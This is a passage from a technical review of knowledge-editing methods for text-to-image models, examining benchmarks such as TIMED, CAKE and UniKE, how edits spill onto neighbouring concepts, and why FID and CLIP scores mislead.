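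The most likely explanation is that some pictures pass with only one of the two people in them. A picture of Tim Cook hiking with a stranger still matches much of the prompt "Tim Cook and Jeff Bezos hiking in the mountains". The threshold also comes from the unedited model's attempts at that prompt, so if those often show only one recognizable man, the required score will be low. Asking a vision-language judge about each person separately would show whether this explanation is right.

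### Rewriting the prompt instead of the model

MPE scores highest on four of the five CAKE tests, although it does not change the image model. In the same study, it also has the highest efficacy and generality on RoAD (90.9% and 89.3%) and TIMED (97.0% and 91.6%).

It stores each edit as a pair of phrases and processes a new prompt in a loop:

1. A retrieval model, Contriever, finds the stored edit closest in meaning to the prompt.
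2. A language model decides whether the prompt refers to the edited subject in any wording. If it does not, the loop ends.
3. If it does, the language model replaces the reference with the new text.
4. The loop starts again with the remaining edits, so that a prompt can receive several replacements.

GPT-3.5 Turbo carried out the second and third steps, guided by worked examples. One example changes "The lead singer of Nightwish standing on the stage" to "Elvis Presley standing on the stage".

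If GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites the prompt correctly, the image model receives the destination prompt and nearly all its pictures pass the threshold, but hardly any pass if the prompt stays unchanged. MPE's score of 63% on paraphrases is therefore close to the share that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote correctly. Retrieval cannot explain the failures in the single-edit test, because the list of edits contained only the relevant one. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably raise the score a good deal, because current language models are much better at recognizing that the leader of the United States is its president.

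Whether this counts as editing a model depends on the definition. Gu and colleagues define the goal by the pictures alone. For an edit from phrase *e* to phrase *t*, they require

*f*ₑdited(*x*, *p*) = *f*(*x*, *t*) if *p* is a paraphrase of *e*, and *f*ₑdited(*x*, *p*) = *f*(*x*, *p*) otherwise

A perfect rewriter meets this definition exactly, while an edit to the weights can only approximate it. Someone who uses the model through a website can't tell the two apart. But the rewriter is a separate program, so anyone who downloads the model's published weights without it gets the old default. Rewriting also requires a call to a language model for every prompt, while TIME adds no computation when generating a picture.

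The rest of the prompt should also be able to override a default, but a fixed substitution may prevent this. Orgad and colleagues edited "physician" to produce a more equal mix of men and women, and the edited model still drew only women for "a pregnant doctor". A system that inserted "male" or "female" at random would turn that prompt into "a pregnant male doctor" about half the time. A good language model could use the word "pregnant" to leave the prompt unchanged, so the objection applies more to mechanical substitution than to rewriting in general.

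A weak edit to the weights may produce a face halfway between two people, but a rewriting error can replace the whole subject. Gu and colleagues mention "flag of the United States" becoming "Tim Cook". They also warn that an attacker with access to the list of edits could insert new ones.

A provider who controls the website can rewrite users' prompts instead of editing the model, so a weight-editing method that performs worse than rewriting needs some other advantage to justify its use. Rewriting does not help someone who distributes weights or wants to know where a model stores its defaults. Benchmarks can serve both groups by including a prompt rewriter as a reference point alongside the oracle.

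### UniKE: from an edited sentence to a picture

UniKE (Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether edits to a unified model's text output carry over to the images it generates. It covers three models, Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2. In each, a language model processes the prompt and passes its internal vectors to a diffusion transformer, which generates the image. The edits change only middle layers of the language model.

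The benchmark has 2,971 edit subjects. The edits change an attribute (colour, material, shape, size or pattern) for 964 of them and a relation (affiliation, creator, location or occupation) for the other 2,007. The language model Gemini 3.0 Flash generated the attribute edits, and the relation edits come from existing text benchmarks, including CounterFact. Gao and colleagues removed relations that a picture cannot show, such as citizenship or the origin of a name.

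Each edit is an unfinished sentence with a new ending. For example, "The color of the tomato is" should now end in "blue". The image prompt must not mention or hint at the old or new answer, so if the model draws a blue tomato, the colour has to come from the edit. "A close-up photo of a tomato sliced on a wooden cutting board" is acceptable, but it would not be if it included the word "sapphire".

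The same rule applies to relation edits. To test whether an edited model treats a certain motorcycle as made by Porsche, the evaluation uses a prompt for a close-up of the logo on the motorcycle's fuel tank, and a vision-language model checks whether the logo reads "Porsche".

Attribute edits have up to four stages:

| Stage | Test cases | What the prompt requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 959 | The object by itself |
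| 2 | 874 | The object in a realistic setting |
| 3 | 858 | A complex scene in which several things interact |
| 4 | 837 | A product or direct use that should inherit the attribute |

With one case for each relation edit, this makes 5,535 test cases. The numbers fall from stage to stage because Gao and colleagues dropped cases whose result would not be visible.

One edit gives peacocks a floral pattern in place of their eye-spots. The first-stage prompt is for a peacock against a white backdrop, the second for a peacock in a tropical garden, and the fourth for a scarf inspired by a peacock. Only the fourth stage in these benchmarks tests whether an edit also changes things that should follow from it, and some of these consequences are less certain than others. Blue tomatoes would make blue sauce, but a scarf inspired by a floral peacock could still be plain.

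### Success in text, failure in pictures

Gao and colleagues tested three editors built for language models: MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit. PMET is a later method related to MEMIT, and AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. The widely quoted comparison of 92% success in text with 18.5% in pictures combines results from different models. The 92% is AlphaEdit's text score for relation edits in OmniGen2, where only 13.2% of the pictures were correct. The 18.5% is PMET's picture score for all edits in BLIP3o-4B, where 76.3% succeeded in text.

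PMET's results allow a fairer comparison, because its success in text was similar in all three models:

| Model | New answer in text | Correct pictures, direct | Model states the new fact first | Correct pictures after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 53.6% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 11.4% | 52.0% | 16.0% |

In the direct test, the model receives only the image prompt. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the edited model first writes a short explanation of what the picture should show, then receives that explanation along with the image prompt. The model isn't given the right answer, so the explanation helps only if it reflects the edit.

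Writing the fact out nearly triples Ovis-U1's share of correct pictures, and the 18.6-point gain is the largest in the study. BLIP3o-4B gains less than a point, small enough to be chance, and its result for relation edits falls slightly, from 21.0% to 20.8%. This step resembles MPE, except that the fact comes from the model's edited weights instead of an external list.

The headline scores seem to cover only the easiest attribute prompts. Every attribute score matches a whole number of cases out of 959, the size of the first stage. BLIP3o-4B's 13.35%, for example, is 128 cases. Gao and colleagues report later-stage results only with the explanation step, so we don't know how often the models draw a blue tomato in a busy scene, or blue tomato sauce, without it.

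The results by stage, averaged over the three models, show where the edits stop spreading:

- The text score falls by about 70% between the first and second stages, although the sentence still names the object and the attribute. It changes little at the third stage and falls again at the fourth.
- The share of explanations that state the new fact falls by about a tenth at the second stage and by about a quarter by the fourth.
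- The share of correct pictures falls by 35% to 40% between the first stage and the later ones.

Part of each fall may come from how Gao and colleagues calculated the results. They normalized all the stages by the size of the first. If this means they divided the successes at every stage by 959, the cases they dropped count as failures. The second stage has 9% fewer cases than the first, which would account for nearly all of the fall in stated facts at that stage. Correcting for the dropped cases would shrink the fall in correct pictures to about 30%, but the fall in the text score would still be about two thirds.

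It also agrees with the findings on CAKE. EMCID lost about 40% of its successes there when the edited phrase appeared in a longer prompt, and here most of the text edits fail when the sentence also mentions a setting. Harder tests of spread, such as paraphrases and derived products, lower the scores further, but in both studies the largest drop comes with the first change to the original wording.

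Some edits spread more easily than others. With the explanation step, size edits succeeded most often and shape edits least often. Among relations, occupations did best, since a uniform or a tool can show them. Creators did worst, because a picture rarely shows who made something.

### Why the pictures lag behind

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the connection between the language model and the image generator. An edit succeeds in text if it makes the new word the most likely next word. To change a picture, it must also alter the vectors that the language model passes to the image generator, by enough and in a direction that the generator can use.

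They measured these alterations in 100 cases edited with PMET. For two vectors *a* and *b*, they used the cosine distance

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

| Model | Change in the language model's output | Change in the generator's input, direct | Change in the generator's input, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
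| Ovis-U1 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 0.139 | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.092 |

The first column averages the distances for individual tokens, so its numbers are not comparable with those in the other two, which use averages over the whole prompt. The explanation makes the change in the generator's input 8.6 times as large in Ovis-U1, 5.1 times in OmniGen2 and 2.1 times in BLIP3o-4B. The measurements fit the picture scores fairly well. The edit changes the language model's output most in BLIP3o-4B, which also draws the most correct pictures directly, and the explanation changes the generator's input most in Ovis-U1, which also gains most from the explanation.

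Gao and colleagues also examined a fixed matrix in Ovis-U1 that compresses vectors of 4,096 numbers to 1,536 before they reach the image generator. It preserved about 35% of the edit's squared length, close to the 37.5% expected for a random direction. Within the generator, the change stayed almost the same size from layer to layer, so the loss seems to happen before image generation begins.

The compression cannot fully explain the result for Ovis-U1, however, because the edit's effect was already the weakest of the three models before it reached the matrix. The measurements with the explanation step also include the effect of adding any text to the prompt, whether or not it states the new fact. And three models are too few to establish a relationship between these distances and picture quality.

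Some failures may occur because the model cannot draw the requested image, whether or not it has been edited. UniKE includes requests for things such as a cube-shaped watermelon and a violin made of glass, and Gao and colleagues report no oracle score for how often the unedited models can draw these things when the prompt states them. Results from the explanation step suggest that they often cannot, since BLIP3o-4B stated the new fact in 53% of cases but drew it correctly in only 19%. TIMED's filter removes most edits that the model cannot draw, so its generality scores and UniKE's picture scores measure different things.

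The results also lack a baseline from the unedited models. The judge might mark some pictures correct even without an edit, especially for size, where a close-up can make an ant look larger than a shoe. The share of pictures that are correct because of the edits could therefore be lower than 18.5%.

UniKE also has no test for unintended changes in pictures. Gao and colleagues describe locality, which requires unrelated knowledge to stay the same, as one of the three usual criteria, but their results cover only the new answer in text, the new fact in the explanation and the correct picture. They report no scores for negative prompts and no FID.

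Because of this omission, an editor that turned every fruit blue could score well on UniKE's blue apples. The omission matters because UniKE applies its edits one after another to the same model, which allows damage to accumulate. For BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2, it also relaxes AlphaEdit's protection of existing knowledge, since the full restriction left too little room for the edits. UniKE limits the size of each update to keep image generation stable, but reports no measurements of the result.

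## Whether neighbouring concepts stay the same

To test whether an edit affects other concepts, TIMED uses negative prompts about subjects close to the edited one. Two studies of concept erasure, which removes a concept from a model, suggest how much this closeness matters. Both erased "English Springer", a breed of spaniel. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE for the erasure, then tested nine other categories, including churches, golf balls and French horns but no other dogs. A classifier recognized the right category in 76.6% of the model's pictures before the erasure and 78.9% after it, so UCE seemed to have no side effects. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also tested closely related concepts, and the model became significantly worse at drawing all of them. The two studies may have used different erasure methods, so the comparison is rough.

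Erasing a concept can also damage concepts that are not close to it but that the model already drew unreliably. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) and "oboe" got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. Before any erasure, the model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for other concepts. Negatives chosen only for closeness would miss this kind of damage.

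### What a pass means

When the edited model draws "a cat", the picture passes if CLIP places it closer to "a cat" than to "a green cat". As with positive prompts, only the difference between the two texts counts, so the result depends mostly on how green the picture is. A cat with a dog's muzzle or five legs can pass if its fur is an ordinary colour, and so can a brown dog.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found damage of this kind in neighbouring concepts. After a concept was erased, pictures of concepts that only resembled it contained visual artifacts. TIMED's edits may do less harm, because recolouring a concept is a less drastic change than erasing it, but the specificity score would hardly reflect any such damage.

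He and colleagues show an example from TIME in which, after an edit from "bear" to "polar bear", the prompt "a panda" produced a panda's head on a polar bear's body. CLIP compares this image with the texts "a panda" and "a polar panda". Both mention a panda, so the result depends on what CLIP associates with "polar", which could be snow as much as white fur. The test might therefore pass the hybrid if it stood on a green lawn and fail an ordinary panda in a snowfield.

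RoAD's negatives for roles give CLIP an easier choice than TIMED's, probably because "Prince Harry" and "Prince William" differ more than "a cat" and "a green cat". Using the same version of CLIP, Arad and colleagues measured the unedited model's specificity as 99.4% on RoAD and 95.7% on TIMED.

Adding Gu and colleagues' minimum CLIP score to the forced choice would catch many of these failures. Another check is to compare pictures made with the same seed before and after the edit. Gandikota and colleagues did this for artists whose styles they had not erased, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. A perfect edit would leave a neighbour's picture unchanged, so any difference is collateral change. However, a high LPIPS score could result from either a deformed cat or a healthy one in a new pose.

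### How a change to "dog" reaches "wolf"

How far TIME's edits spread follows from the way it chooses the new matrices. For the key matrix *W*, Orgad and colleagues look for the new matrix *W*′ that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖*W*′*cᵢ* − *kᵢ*\*‖² + λ‖*W*′ − *W*‖²

Here the *cᵢ* are the vectors of the source prompt's tokens, and the *kᵢ*\* are the keys that the same tokens have in the destination prompt. The first term measures how far the edit is from its target, and the second is the penalty on changes. The exact solution, in which *I* is the identity matrix, is

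*W*′ = (λ*W* + Σᵢ *kᵢ*\**cᵢ*ᵀ)(λ*I* + Σᵢ *cᵢcᵢ*ᵀ)⁻¹

The formula for the value matrix has the same form.

Orgad and colleagues do not work out what this does to a neighbour, but a simplified case takes only a few lines. Suppose that the source prompt is a single token, "dog", with vector *c*. Subtracting *W* from both sides gives

*W*′ − *W* = (*k*\* − *Wc*) *c*ᵀ(λ*I* + *cc*ᵀ)⁻¹

Because (λ*I* + *cc*ᵀ)*c* = (λ + |*c*|²)*c*, the factor *c*ᵀ(λ*I* + *cc*ᵀ)⁻¹ simplifies to *c*ᵀ / (λ + |*c*|²). The key of a neighbour with vector *n* therefore shifts by

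(*k*\* − *Wc*) × (*c* · *n*) / (λ + |*c*|²)

The fraction is the neighbour's share of the change wanted for "dog".

Suppose |*c*|² = 1 and "wolf" overlaps with "dog" by *c* · *n* = 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the key for "dog" moves 1/1.1, or 91%, of the way to its target, and "wolf" receives 0.8/1.1, or 73%, of the same change. With λ = 1, the figures are 50% and 40%. In both cases "wolf" receives 80% as much of the change as "dog". In this simplified case, λ affects only the strength of the edit, and the ratio between neighbour and source depends only on their vectors.

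A weaker edit can still help, because a picture may change colour only when the shift is large enough. Suppose an animal turns green once it receives 60% of the change. With λ = 0.1, both the dog and the wolf turn green, and with λ = 1, neither does. Any value between about 0.33 and 0.67 produces a green dog and an ordinary wolf.

The edit should also apply to positive prompts such as "chihuahua". If "chihuahua" has an overlap of 0.7 with "dog" and the same 60% threshold applies, the chihuahua stops turning green before the wolf does, so no value of λ gives the right result for both. Generality and specificity can both be perfect only if every positive prompt overlaps with the source more than every negative prompt does. This is not guaranteed, because an encoder trained on captions may place "dog" closer to "wolf" than to an uncommon breed.

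TIME uses four phrasings of the source prompt, each padded to 77 tokens, so the sums in the actual edit can include up to 308 vectors. Many of these vectors belong to padding, which may be similar in "a dog" and "a wolf", so editing one prompt could also affect the other. Adding λ*I* is also necessary for the sum to have an inverse, because the vectors have 768 numbers each and there are at most 308 of them. Orgad and colleagues report that the solution becomes numerically unstable when λ is below 0.01.

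The size of the shift is not enough to predict the pictures, so an evaluation still needs to examine them. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also describes each erasure as a fixed direction of change multiplied by how strongly a prompt activates it. This formula explains why an edit spreads, and the paper uses it to design CEASE, a method for making many erasures in succession. After 100 erasures, UCE had shifted the values for unrelated prompts slightly less than CEASE had, yet UCE's pictures were far worse, with an FID of 241 against the unedited model's pictures, compared with 46 for CEASE.

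### Trading generality for specificity

Orgad and colleagues illustrate the effect of λ with an edit that puts cows on a beach. With a small λ, the edit carries over to paintings of cows, but it also puts goats on the beach. As λ increases, the edit stops affecting goats, but it also stops affecting paintings of cows.

They also tested eight values of λ on TIMED's eight tuning entries. The table shows the results with both matrices edited:

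| λ | Generality, four phrasings | Specificity, four phrasings | Generality, one phrasing | Specificity, one phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 62.3% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% | 60.2% | 67.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 64.5% | 61.1% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 65.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 67.2% | 57.3% | 68.0% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% | 46.6% | 67.5% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% | 37.0% | 71.6% |
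| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% | 21.6% | 81.6% |

As λ increases, generality falls long before specificity recovers. With four phrasings, raising λ from 0.1 to 10,000 lowers generality by 18.5 points and raises specificity by 1.1 points. With one phrasing, raising λ from 0.01 to 1,000 lowers generality by 18 points and barely changes specificity. Specificity clearly recovers only at the largest values of λ, where the edit takes effect in a third of the positive images or fewer.

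If |*c*|² were 1 in the simplified case, a λ of 100 would leave "dog" with 1% of the intended change, and the edit would fail. In the table, generality is still about 60% at λ = 100, so the real vectors must be much longer, and there are many of them.

With many vectors, λ no longer weakens every part of the edit equally. Raising it first suppresses the parts that depend on directions few of the vectors share, and barely affects the parts that depend on directions most of them share. The dog-specific part of the edit probably belongs to the first group, and features common to any short prompt about an animal to the second. If so, raising λ removes the dog-specific part first and leaves the part that also affects cats, which would explain the pattern in the table. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Eight entries also provide only 40 negative prompts, so a single neighbour that fails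 with every seed lowers specificity by 2.5 points.

Changing the method can work better than changing λ. Editing only the value matrices, with λ at 0.1 and four phrasings, lowers generality by 8 points and raises specificity by 4. Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned the text encoder towards the same targets. One version nearly matched TIME on generality (67.1% against 67.8%) but had much lower specificity (37.7% against 65.4%). On the tuning entries, ReFACT does better editing layer 9 than layer 1 on both generality (77.1% against 71.8%) and specificity (86.6% against 80.7%). The trade-off between the two scores therefore depends on the method, and comparing methods at equal generality shows which one controls spill better.

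A single λ also suits some edits better than others. Orgad and colleagues found that TIME applied some edits too weakly and others too strongly, and they suggest choosing λ automatically for each edit. When they balanced the gender of people in various professions, they chose λ separately for each profession, with values ranging from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. A provider making one edit could also choose λ for that edit, checking it on a few neighbouring concepts that the provider selects.

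### Naming the neighbours to protect

Gandikota and colleagues show that TIME's general penalty is equivalent to preserving the output for 768 artificial vectors, one per coordinate. None of these vectors represents a wolf, but UCE's list of concepts to preserve can include wolves.

The simplified case shows what such a list can do. Suppose that "dog", "wolf" and "fox" all overlap with each other by 0.8, and that the editor keeps λ at 0.1 but also asks the matrix to preserve its output for "wolf". The same algebra with two vectors instead of one gives these shifts, as percentages of the full change wanted for "dog":

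| Word | No list, λ = 0.1 | No list, λ = 1 | "Wolf" on the list, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 91% | 50% | 81% |
| Wolf | 73% | 40% | 14% |
| Fox | 73% | 40% | 42% |

Listing "wolf" protects it far better than raising λ does, and weakens the edit less. It also partly protects "fox", which is not on the list. Similarly, Gandikota and colleagues found that preserving some artists while erasing others substantially reduced interference, even for artists they had neither erased nor preserved.

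Listing neighbours to preserve can reduce generality, because a puppy with the same overlaps as the fox would also drop from 73% to 42%, so an editor may also need to list relatives, such as the puppy, that should change.

Even with the list, UCE lost at least as much specificity as TIME on TIMED. The result depends on which concepts the list contains. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* surveys methods that solve for new matrices directly and concludes that they differ in how well they isolate a concept without harming unrelated features.

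### What EmbEdit reveals about shared words

Because EmbEdit cannot affect a prompt without the edited word, it provides an unusual test of the benchmark itself. If none of TIMED's negatives contained an edited word, EmbEdit's specificity would equal the unedited model's. In the single-edit tests by He and colleagues, it was clearly lower:

| | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity | Loss of specificity |
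|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 11.0% | 12.0% | 88.6% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, TIME | 87.2% | 69.9% | 66.5% | 22.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, EmbEdit | 93.2% | 82.7% | 77.1% | 11.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL, unedited | 8.7% | 8.2% | 94.2% | |
| Stable Diffusion XL, TIME | 81.0% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 14.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL, EmbEdit | 92.9% | 77.9% | 87.7% | 6.5 points |

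Chance cannot explain the loss, because He and colleagues scored the unedited version 1.4 twice on the negative prompts, once as the baseline and once as the oracle, and got nearly the same result (88.56% and 88.57%). The 11.47-point loss must come from negative prompts that contain an edited word or part of one.

This gives a lower limit on how common such prompts are. Let *s* be their share of the 520 negatives. Even if all their pictures passed before the edit and none did afterwards, specificity would fall by only 100*s* points. Therefore

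100*s* ≥ 88.56 − 77.09 = 11.47, so *s* ≥ 0.115

At least 60 of the 520 negative prompts must share a word, or part of one, with the edit. The true number is probably higher, because no edit succeeds every time. EmbEdit raised the rate at which CLIP found the attribute in positive prompts by 70.7 points, from 12.0% to 82.7%. If it affects negatives with a shared word equally strongly, their share *s* is 11.47 / 70.7, or about 16% (84 prompts). None of the ten negatives in the entries for green dogs and polar bears has this overlap. Orgad and colleagues published the prompts as a data file, so a word search would give the exact number.

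An edit to one concept can change others that share a word with it, as He and colleagues explain. Editing "ice cream" to "strawberry ice cream" changes the embeddings of both "ice" and "cream", so the prompt "a bucket of ice" then produces strawberry-coloured ice. They expect the same problem with "ice hockey" and "face cream". Shared parts of words could also matter. CLIP splits "McDonald's" into a name and a separate "'s", so an edit that changed both parts would also affect "Wendy's".

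With the same prompts, EmbEdit's loss on XL is only about half as large. He and colleagues suggest that XL's two text encoders help confine an edit. TIME's specificity also fell by less on XL, but its generality was much lower there, so its edits may have been weaker. The best value of λ on XL is also unclear, since the main text gives 50 and the supplement gives 10,000.

Shared words may also cause much of TIME's unintended effect on neighbouring concepts. If TIME affected those negative prompts as strongly as EmbEdit did, they would account for about half of the 22.1 points it lost on version 1.4. The other half would come from neighbours such as wolves, whose names only have similar vectors.

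Methods that use context can sometimes avoid the problem. Arad and colleagues show that ReFACT can make the same strawberry edit without colouring ice. The edited key comes from the last word, "cream", whose vector also contains information from "ice", so "ice" on its own has a different key. This protection is weaker when both prompts end in the same word, as with CAKE's negative "flag of the United States" after an edit to "the president of the United States". ReFACT's low specificity on CAKE is consistent with this, since the unedited model nearly always passes the same test.

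Prompts with shared words are fair tests, since nobody who orders strawberry ice cream wants pink ice in every bucket. But they measure a different ability from prompts about wolves. Together with the positives, they give four cases:

| | Prompt contains an edited word | Prompt does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Should change | "An angry dog", after an edit to "a dog" | "A puppy", after the same edit |
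| Should stay the same | "A bucket of ice", after an edit to "ice cream" | "A wolf", after an edit to "a dog" |

A method that responds only to the edited word gets "an angry dog" and "a wolf" right and the other two wrong. Most of TIMED's prompts are of the first two kinds, so the benchmark favours EmbEdit. Negative prompts, like positive ones, therefore need separate scores for those with and without an edited word.

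Researchers who edit language models also have reason to look at drops in score rather than raw scores. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) notes that the usual editing metrics, including the one for neighbouring facts, may be unreliable, so it focuses on how scores change from one stage to the next.

### Disputed neighbours

Every negative prompt names a subject that the edit is supposed to leave unchanged, but some of TIMED's negatives name subjects that many people would not expect to stay the same. One edit turns "plinth" into "wooden plinth", with "pedestal" as a negative. Both words can mean a base for a statue. If the edited model draws a wooden pedestal, TIMED counts it as a failure, but a provider who wants wooden plinths in a game would probably want wooden pedestals too.

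He and his colleagues noticed the conflict when they applied many edits to one model, because TIMED also has an edit that turns "pedestal" into "wooden pedestal". A wooden pedestal counts as a failure after the first edit alone but a success after both. For that experiment, they removed 27 of the 104 entries, including the green-dog entry, because of these conflicts and other problems, such as prompts with two meanings and edits they considered unnatural. They kept all 104 for single edits, so the disputed negatives still affect those scores.

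The polar-bear entry has a different problem. Its negatives include "a panda", but giant pandas are bears. Whether the edit should affect them may depend on whether someone wants all bears to be white or just wants polar bears in place of brown bears. In another case, where an edit to software developers also changed CEOs, TIME calls it debatable whether this was desirable.

Gao, Xu and colleagues ruled out some of these cases by requiring that a negative not be a kind of the edited subject. This rule would exclude pandas as a negative for bears. Whether it would exclude pedestals depends on which dictionary is used. Another option would be to ask several people whether each neighbour should change, and to report separately the neighbours they disagree on.

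A few disputed prompts make little difference to the total, since each changes specificity by at most 0.19 percentage points. But if 50 of the 520 were disputable and TIME had changed every picture from them, leaving them out would raise its specificity from 68.3% to about 76%. That is a larger gain than adjusting λ could achieve without losing most of the edit.

The right boundary depends on the purpose of the edit, so the person making the edit is better placed to draw it than a benchmark designer. UCE already allows this through its list of concepts to preserve. However, an editor could fill that list with the benchmark's own negatives and score well without protecting anything else. A fair test of such a method therefore needs neighbours that are not on the list, like the artists whom Gandikota and colleagues neither erased nor preserved.

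## Changes that no negative prompt looks for

Negative prompts cover a few chosen neighbours of the edited subject, but an edit can change things that none of them mention, including other features of the subject. When Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to add glasses to a celebrity, the edited model drew the glasses but also changed the whole face. TIME preserved the face better.

A forced-choice test between the celebrity's name and the same name with glasses would probably count ReFACT's picture as a success, since a stranger wearing glasses could pass as easily as the right person. Arad and colleagues also show an edit from "Messi" to "Messi playing basketball", and a picture of almost any basketball player might pass the same kind of test.

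Objects can also lose their identity. When He and colleagues used EmbEdit to make mushrooms purple, the results were no longer shaped like mushrooms, a failure they attribute to the rarity of purple mushrooms. Such a picture could still pass the forced choice because it is purple.

Scoring the subject and the attribute separately would expose these failures. A face-recognition model could compare the celebrity's face before and after the edit, and a vision-language model could check first whether a picture shows a mushroom and then whether the mushroom is purple.

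The part of the model that a method edits may also matter. Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to give people six different facial expressions, editing one layer of the text encoder at a time. Lower layers affected expressions more, while layer 7 had worked best for RoAD and layer 9 for TIMED. A layer with a good average score on tuning entries may therefore be a poor choice for changing one facial feature.

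An edit may preserve the subject of a prompt but lose other things the prompt names. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) tested this after erasing Van Gogh's style, using prompts that named the style along with other concepts. The score for the style fell by 79.3% and the score for the other concepts by 12.4%. Efficacy and generality don't separately measure such losses.

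### FID and CLIP score

Researchers usually test the rest of the model on captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. The edited model generates a picture for each caption, and researchers compute two scores from the pictures. The CLIP score is the average similarity between the pictures and their captions. FID compares the generated pictures as a group with real photographs.

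To calculate FID, an image classifier called Inception converts every picture into 2,048 numbers, or features. Let *μ*ᵣ and *Σ*ᵣ be the average and the covariance matrix of the features of the real photographs, and *μ*ₘ and *Σ*ₘ the same for the model's pictures. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Then

FID = ‖*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ₘ‖² + Tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*ₘ − 2√(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*ₘ))

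Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the root is a matrix square root. The first term measures the difference between the average pictures, and the second the difference in how the pictures vary. A lower FID is better, and two sets with the same average and covariance score zero.

Orgad and colleagues generated 30,000 pictures with 104 edited models, using 289 captions for all but one of them, and compared the pooled pictures with the whole MS-COCO validation set. FID improved from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.24 to 30.88. They concluded that TIME doesn't affect the model's overall quality, although the same edits lowered specificity by 22 points.

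Both results can be correct, because few captions describe anything close to an edited subject. If 3% of captions mention a dog, the model with green dogs draws images for about nine captions with dogs and 280 without. MS-COCO's object categories also don't include similar animals such as wolves, foxes and hyenas. Yet *TILDE* (2026), which proposes a method for erasing concepts, predicts that most collateral damage will occur on prompts close to the target.

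Pooling can also hide a badly damaged model. With only one feature, FID reduces to

(*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ₘ)² + (*σ*ᵣ − *σ*ₘ)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real photographs and in the pictures from 103 of the edited models. The last model is broken, and its pictures have an average of 5 with the same standard deviation. Its own FID is 25. In a pool with equal numbers of pictures from all 104 models, the average is about 0.05 and the standard deviation about 1.11, so the FID is only 0.015.

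Reporting FID for each edited model would not solve the problem, because 289 pictures are far too few to estimate how 2,048 features vary together. The CLIP score is easier to report for each model, since it is a simple average. But a picture can match its caption well and still contain a deformed hand.

FID can improve even when an edit does harm. It measures how far a model's images are from real photographs, and the unedited model's images are already some distance away, so an edit can reduce that distance by accident. When Gu and colleagues tested EMCID on CAKE, its edits improved FID from 33.41 to 32.65, although specificity was only 20%.

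FID does respond to severe damage. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that produced only noise after many TIME edits had an FID of 243 in tests by He and colleagues. Results are mixed for less severe damage. TIME's edits on RoAD raised FID by nearly five points in Arad and colleagues' tests but lowered it from 33.41 to 31.60 in Gu and colleagues' tests.

### Why FID differs between papers

The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a different FID in each of these three studies:

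| Study | Generated images | Unedited model | After TIME's edits on TIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | 30,000 | 12.67 | 12.10 |
| Gu and colleagues | 5,000 | 33.41 | 31.78 |
| He and colleagues | 3,000 | 40.13 | 40.46 |

Most of the difference probably comes from the number of images. The covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and estimating them from fewer images produces larger errors, which tend to raise FID. If this increase is proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of generated images, the first and last rows imply an FID of about 28 for 5,000 images. Gu and colleagues report a higher value, perhaps because they also used fewer real photographs.

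An FID of 12 in one paper and 40 in another therefore do not show which model produces better images. Even within a paper, small changes mean little. EmbEdit cannot affect a caption that does not contain an edited word, but He and colleagues report that it raised FID from 40.13 to 40.71 on version 1.4 and lowered it from 37.65 to 37.26 on XL.

CLIP scores also can't be compared directly across studies, because the studies used different versions of CLIP or different scales. The unedited version 1.4 scores 31.24 in the tests by Orgad and colleagues, 26.50 in those by Arad and colleagues and 0.426 in those by Gu and colleagues.

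FID's bias depends on the model as well as the number of images, so even when every model is tested with the same number of images, one can score better than another just because its bias is smaller. Chong and Forsyth showed this in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and Where to Find Them* (2020), and proposed calculating FID for several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite number of images.

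FID also assumes that the features follow a normal distribution. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2023) criticized this assumption and showed that FID can contradict human ratings and miss distortions. It proposed CMMD, which compares CLIP features using maximum mean discrepancy. CMMD doesn't assume a normal distribution and needs fewer images than FID. It addresses FID's statistical problems, but an evaluator who pools images from unrelated captions can still miss damage to the images of wolves.

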